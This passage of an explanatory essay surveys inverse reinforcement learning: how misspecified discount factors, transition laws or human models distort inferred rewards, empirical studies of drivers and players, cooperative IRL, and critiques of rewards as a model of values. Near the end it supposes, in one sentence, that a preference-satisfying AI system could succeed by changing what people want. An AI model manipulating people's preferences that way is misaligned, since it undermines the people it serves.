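A wrong temperature is harmless by these standards because it only multiplies the recovered reward by a positive number. It can still matter if the reward class is limited, or if an observer compares the rewards recovered from two demonstrators.

A wrong discount factor or transition law can distort the inferred reward under any of the three models. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that small errors in either would still give a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this expectation can be wrong.

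To measure the error, they take the smallest reward in each equivalence class, scale it to length one, and halve the distance between the two results. This halved distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Up to constant factors, a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range between the best and worst policies. Their theorems show that if the observer's discount factor or transition law is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. The result on discount factors requires only that actions have some effect on the next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the conclusion to most natural models of behaviour.

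In an example of the result on discount factors, a borrower can either take a loan, receiving 90 now and repaying 100 one step later, or decline and receive 0.5. With her discount factor of γ = 0.89, the loan is worth 90 − 89 = 1, so she prefers it by 0.5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 values the loan at 90 − 90 = 0. To explain a preference of that size, he has to add a reward of 1 for taking the loan, as if she enjoyed borrowing. At γ = 0.9, the learned reward then makes the loan worth 0.5 more than declining, although under her true reward it is worth 0.5 less.

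Skalse and Abate illustrate a wrong transition law with a slippery grid, where the action "right" moves the demonstrator right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give leftward moves the negatives of the corresponding rightward values, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. But for an observer who believes that every move goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

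This example needs a reward that depends on the next state. For rewards of the form r(s, a), the inversion formula gives the size of the error. Let γ′ and P′ be the discount factor and transition law that the demonstrator uses, γ and P those that the observer assumes, and V her soft value function. Her true reward is τ log π + V − γ′P′V, while the observer can return τ log π + V − γPV. The learned reward therefore exceeds the true one by

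(γ′P′ − γP)V,

apart from shaping under the observer's own assumptions. In the loan example, V is −100 just before the repayment, so an error of −0.01 in the discount factor adds 1 to the reward for borrowing.

The error is thus proportional to the mistake about the demonstrator multiplied by the size of her values. It is serious when those values are large compared with the differences that decide her choices. Dividing every payment by 100 would leave both rankings unchanged, so limiting the size of rewards doesn't remove the theorem's worst case. The division would, however, reduce the loss from choosing wrongly from 0.5 to 0.005. The theorems are therefore most worrying for choices that balance large costs against large benefits at different times.

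In the same paper, Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about small errors in the policy. If the class includes every reward of some fixed size, and similar rewards always produce similar policies, then two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite order. The reversed reward in the previous section is an example.

Restricting the rewards can help. For instance, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a mistake about it does not change them. But the observer must be sure that the true reward meets the restriction.

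### When the reward error stays proportional

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the assumed model by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

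Hong and colleagues' worst case is as bad as the one above. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of recordings, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is within ε of the model in KL divergence, for every state and every reward. The recorded actions are the most likely ones under the demonstrator's true reward, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible value. The construction changes the policy only at the exact actions in the recordings. With continuous actions, a tall, narrow spike in the probability density adds very little to the KL divergence, but maximum likelihood evaluates the density only at the recorded actions, where the spikes are. Hong and colleagues argue that real biases are unlikely to take this form.

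They then prove a bound for demonstrators without such spikes. Suppose the log-probability of every action, in every state, is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. Write θ* for the true parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model).

For example, suppose the only parameter is the reward gap between two actions, limited to between −3 and 3, with τ = 1. The smallest curvature is then 0.045. If the true gap is 1.05, the model predicts that the demonstrator takes the better action 74% of the time. If she actually takes it 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.01, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.67 in the gap. The observer infers a gap of 1.39, so the actual error is 0.34.

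Taken literally, the concavity condition fails if there is even one state where the parameters don't affect the demonstrator's choice, such as the jam, where the driver has only one action. Concavity on average over the states she visits would probably be enough for the proof. But the likelihood in the two-step example from the section on demonstrations wasn't concave at all, even though the demonstrator was exactly soft-optimal. The proof also assumes that a single set of parameters fits best, which excludes the driver's two penalties. Skalse and Abate make this criticism too, and add that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite order.

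Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself when the demonstrator has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about the transition law. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the error, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 11. By comparison, the divergence is only 1.6 between a demonstrator who always takes the same action and a model that predicts a uniformly random choice.

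In the experiments, the errors in the reward were much smaller than the bounds allow. On three small grids, the unknown parameter was the value of a distant goal, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would take them somewhere unintended or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In every case, the error in the reward was small when the demonstrator diverged only slightly from the model.

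Hong and colleagues repeated the Lunar Lander test with recordings from ten people, many of whom failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The inferred position became more accurate as the mixture became more human. This is encouraging, but the series was designed to end at the exact human policy, and each experiment had only one unknown parameter. A researcher who starts with a plausible but wrong theory of human error may not reach the right answer by refining it.

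### Limits on the demonstrator's suboptimality

In recent work on transfer, Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who don't fit the assumed model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong. They do this by adding an error term proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. More recordings don't reduce that suboptimality, and the quality of the fit doesn't reveal it, as with the driver who overestimated the chance of a jam.

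Kim and colleagues make this quantity an input, through the declared limits on suboptimality described earlier. The limits leave out the entropy term and replace a model of how people make mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they are the normative assumption.

For the 80/20 demonstrator, the two rewards must be non-negative and sum to one. If the first action is better by a gap g, she loses 0.2g on average, and if the second is better by g, she loses 0.8g. Limiting her average loss to 0.2 therefore allows any reward that favours the first action, but allows a reversed reward only if its gap is at most 0.25. A limit of 0.1 would halve that maximum gap, but would also exclude her true reward if its gap were above 0.5.

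Assuming the limits are correct, Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how suboptimal truly optimal behaviour can be under any of the remaining rewards. This worst-case suboptimality is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are small. It can also be small when all the demonstrators are poor, provided that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it. The limits never exclude the constant reward, so the method also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse.

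One test of the method used 20 by 20 grids with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The suboptimality of truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward averaged 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method fitted to the same recordings, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

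A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with a mistake. Their method succeeded 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Part of the advantage may come from the baseline policy, which gives the new method a reference for bad behaviour. The limits are harder to set outside a simulation. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

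## What do these results show about learning human values?

When the demonstrator is a program, a researcher can compare the learned reward with the one that produced the behaviour. Nobody can look up a person's reward, so most studies of people test whether the learned reward predicts how those people behave.

### Predicting which way people drive

In an early example, the Pittsburgh taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. On 53% of these trips, the predicted route covered at least 90% of the distance driven, compared with 43% for the fastest route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), reports predictions of the next turn, the route and the destination. A taxi driver's route may also reflect the passenger's instructions or how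 the fare works, and accurate predictions don't separate these from the driver's own tastes.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published study. It used a road network with 200 million states, 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The main measure was how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the route driven. For cars worldwide, the match rate was 49.6%, up from 42.8% for the previous method, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The relative gain was 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters.

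In a smaller test on cars in nine cities, the result depended heavily on the reward class:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned, linear in road features | 45.5% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% |
| Learned, one parameter per road segment | 49.3% |
| Learned, neural network and one parameter per segment | 50.3% |

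The per-segment parameters account for much of the gain, but they don't describe drivers' general preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The algorithm learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. This improves the directions, but interpreting the reward as a description of drivers' values would wrongly imply that they value passing through the gate.

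Barnes and colleagues expect some learned rewards not to reflect people's true preferences, because some of the recorded routes are noisy or poor. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions.

### Recent studies of people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people plan to the end of a task. Their method learns one reward and several policies, each based on that reward summed over a different number of steps. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method's top prediction matched people's actions 64.7% of the time for road crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with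 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

Behavioural cloning did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%, without learning a reward. Modelling limited foresight therefore seems to correct some of the error caused by a poor model of planning, but predictions this accurate don't require a reward. Kim and colleagues also found that their reward correlated with the standard method's, at about 0.75 and 0.86 on average, but the two methods share most of their assumptions, so they could agree and both be wrong.

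*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more directly about values. In the study, 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game. A player could give onions to another player in a less convenient kitchen, though this took time. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The rewards learned from the two groups reproduced this difference.

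Oliveira and colleagues then used these rewards in a new problem, where an agent decides whether to donate money. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. But the researchers had decided by hand that having an onion in the game corresponds to having money in the new problem, and they didn't ask the participants to make the same donation decisions. They leave comparing the agents' donations with the participants' own, and checking the rewards against the groups' actual values, to future work.

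### Giving people a known aim

Researchers can test more than prediction if they tell people what to aim for. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, had people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with the finished house shown as a transparent blueprint. The reward is known because each correct block brings the building closer to the blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues directly tested the assumption that people are nearly optimal. They trained two simulated builders to maximise the true reward, one of them with an entropy bonus, and compared them with recordings of five people. After three minutes, the simulated builders had completed about 80% of a house, and the people 25%. The average negative log-probability of the people's actions was 12.2 under one builder and 6.9 under the other, but only about 2 under models trained to imitate people. Both builders predicted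 people badly even though they had the correct reward, although a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

Other studies also start from a known reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people the rewards in a delivery game before collecting their preferences, as part of research on getting people to behave more as learning algorithms assume. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), with 101 participants, measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on what it had learned instead of the true reward. Such experiments can show that a method recovers an aim people were given. They provide less evidence about whether people's own aims take the form of a reward, because the experimenter supplied that form.

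### From a reward that fits to what people value

Economists often treat a fitted reward as a measure of welfare. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study by Gillingham and co-authors of car taxes in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They inferred people's preferences from their car ownership and trading, then computed the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

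Changing Denmark's taxes would test the predictions about revenue and emissions. The claim that people would be better off is harder to test because it comes from the inferred reward. It depends on whether that reward describes what people value, not only what they buy.

The theorems take the features of the reward as given. Suppose the driver takes the side streets because she likes passing a bakery. A reward based only on jams and side streets can fit her choices perfectly, but if she moves house, a planner using that reward will send her down side streets with no bakery.

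They also assume a single reward that doesn't change. In the cooking game, the half of the participants who received help from the other player in the second round shared significantly more onions in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help was therefore enough to change the behaviour an algorithm would use to infer how altruistic these people are. In *Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) found that some of a driver's preferences tend to be stable, while others may change as the driver learns the city.

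Behaviour can also change while the reward stays the same, because people learn what their actions lead to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier research, even on uncertain or biased people, assumed a fixed policy, and drops this assumption. Pooling demonstrations from several people causes a similar problem. If one driver takes the side streets on 90% of mornings and another takes them on 10%, the reward that best fits both describes someone who doesn't care which road she takes.

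The theorems also assume one temperature for every choice, but people are more careful about some choices than others. An observer who ignores this can mistake distraction for indifference, as in the earlier comparison of two drivers with different temperatures.

The observer must also know which state the person thinks she is in. A driver who passes close to a cyclist she hasn't noticed may care a great deal about cyclists. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what people pay attention to from their actions. They have demonstrated the method at scale on simulated agents in real driving scenes. The economists' random shocks can represent facts that the observer doesn't see, but the usual model assumes that the shocks are independent from one period to the next. This assumption fails when an unseen fact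 persists, such as a child needing a lift to school every morning.

Finally, many of the algorithms need a simulator. For driving, a road map comes close, since it shows where each turn leads. Nothing comparable exists for choosing a career or a place to raise a family. The person choosing has no reliable simulator either, so her choices depend on both what she wants and what she guesses the consequences will be.

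### A person who teaches and a machine that is unsure

Stuart Russell and colleagues see reward inference as a way to build machines that act in people's interests, but think passively watching an expert is the wrong way to do it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot that adopted a person's reward for morning coffee as its own would learn to get coffee for itself. They add that someone making coffee efficiently teaches the robot little about other things it may need to know, such as where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

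"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the person acts. Because they share the same reward, the robot benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it.

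"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of why acting optimally can be a bad way to teach. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If she maximises the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot infers only that θ is above one half. People with θ in that range value a paperclip at 0.75 on average, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, her own two are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. This lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2. It works even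 though the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't account for the possibility that she is teaching.

The game is hard to solve exactly, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the idea up to the house-building game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Their assistant doesn't see the blueprint, so it infers the house from what the person builds and from corrections, such as the person breaking a misplaced block. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

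*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that passive inference can fail however rational the robot assumes the person to be. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. If the robot starts with a 25% belief in A, seeing the person place a block at the side raises this to at most 40%. The robot then completes shape B, and the person has no move that would stop it. If the robot instead expects the person to teach it, it reasons that she would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion if she wanted B, and correctly concludes that she wants A.

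Critics object that this reasoning assumes people will teach. In the same example, suppose people who want B choose between their two good moves at random. The robot that expects teaching then builds the wrong shape for half of them. If a quarter of people want A, it fails 37.5% of the time, while the passive robot fails 25%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that responds more strongly to a person's actions gives her more control over the result, even if its model of her is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her moves, but a new user might not benefit.

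Teaching can remove ambiguity that efficient behaviour leaves. But the 2016 game still assumes that the person knows her own θ, that θ never changes, and that the robot's initial beliefs are common knowledge.

### Which behaviour is a mistake?

Paul Christiano argues in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that more data and better algorithms would not remove the main difficulty. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer must still find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open.

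The table would include her answers to every question and her attempts to teach, so the cooperative approach wouldn't add any information. Teaching and questions help a real robot because it has only a small part of the table, but it would still need a way to identify which of her answers are mistakes.

Christiano argues that if a machine only has to perform as well as a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always an improvement. To do better than the expert, the machine has to depart from her behaviour in some places, and the model of her mistakes determines where, so he calls the error model "the main affair". We can't identify the right error model by how well it predicts her behaviour, since a perfect prediction includes her mistakes. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

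He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is about right. The route studies fall within this exception. His examples of tasks outside it are designing a city, running a company and setting good policies.

The best reply is probably that researchers can study people's mistakes when they already know what those people are aiming for. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in effect. They combined imitation of people who had been given a blueprint with planning towards that blueprint. The combined model predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation did, and built houses at about the same speed as people. They suggest training language-model assistants in a similar way, using written tasks as the goals. One language model would simulate the user, and another would check whether the assistant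 had completed the task.

This reply works only if people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own aims. That's plausible for slips and limited foresight, but less so for decisions about running a company, where people can disagree about whether a cautious choice was a mistake or reflected what the owner wanted. Christiano's problem therefore seems most serious in the tasks where a machine that outperforms people would matter most.

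### Are values rewards at all?

Christiano assumes that there is something a person wants, even if it's hard to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether a reward function can represent what a person wants in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Their criticism also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgements of their answers, because this method assumes that a reward function can represent what people want.

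One of their objections is that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express a wish such as visiting one's parents at least once a month. A modeller can fix this by including the date of the last visit in the state, but has to know in advance which parts of a person's history matter to that person.

Another objection is that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. Suppose someone is torn between a career in music and one in law, and neither seems better to her. If she valued them equally, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but it may not. Any single reward function has to rank one career higher or rate them equal. If many people like her split evenly between the two, a soft-optimal model fits their choices perfectly by treating them as indifferent. An algorithm could represent her position better by keeping a set of reward functions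 and acting only where they agree, but it would need another rule for cases where they disagree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and from concepts such as fairness or courage. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express could then succeed by changing what they want. This is also a problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because its definition fixes θ before the person and the robot interact.

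Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Choosing a route is an example, since most drivers will trade a few minutes for a quieter road.

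A defender of reward inference can reply that a good assistant also has to work out what the person wants. An assistant that books a trip has to know how much its client minds an early flight, and her past bookings are evidence of how much she does. Norms could then limit what the assistant does with that estimate, for instance by requiring it to ask before spending a large sum. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning supplies one input to a decision, which is a smaller role than Russell and his colleagues have in mind. The smaller role fits the evidence from people better, because the successful applications so far involve narrow tasks or aims that the researchers assigned.
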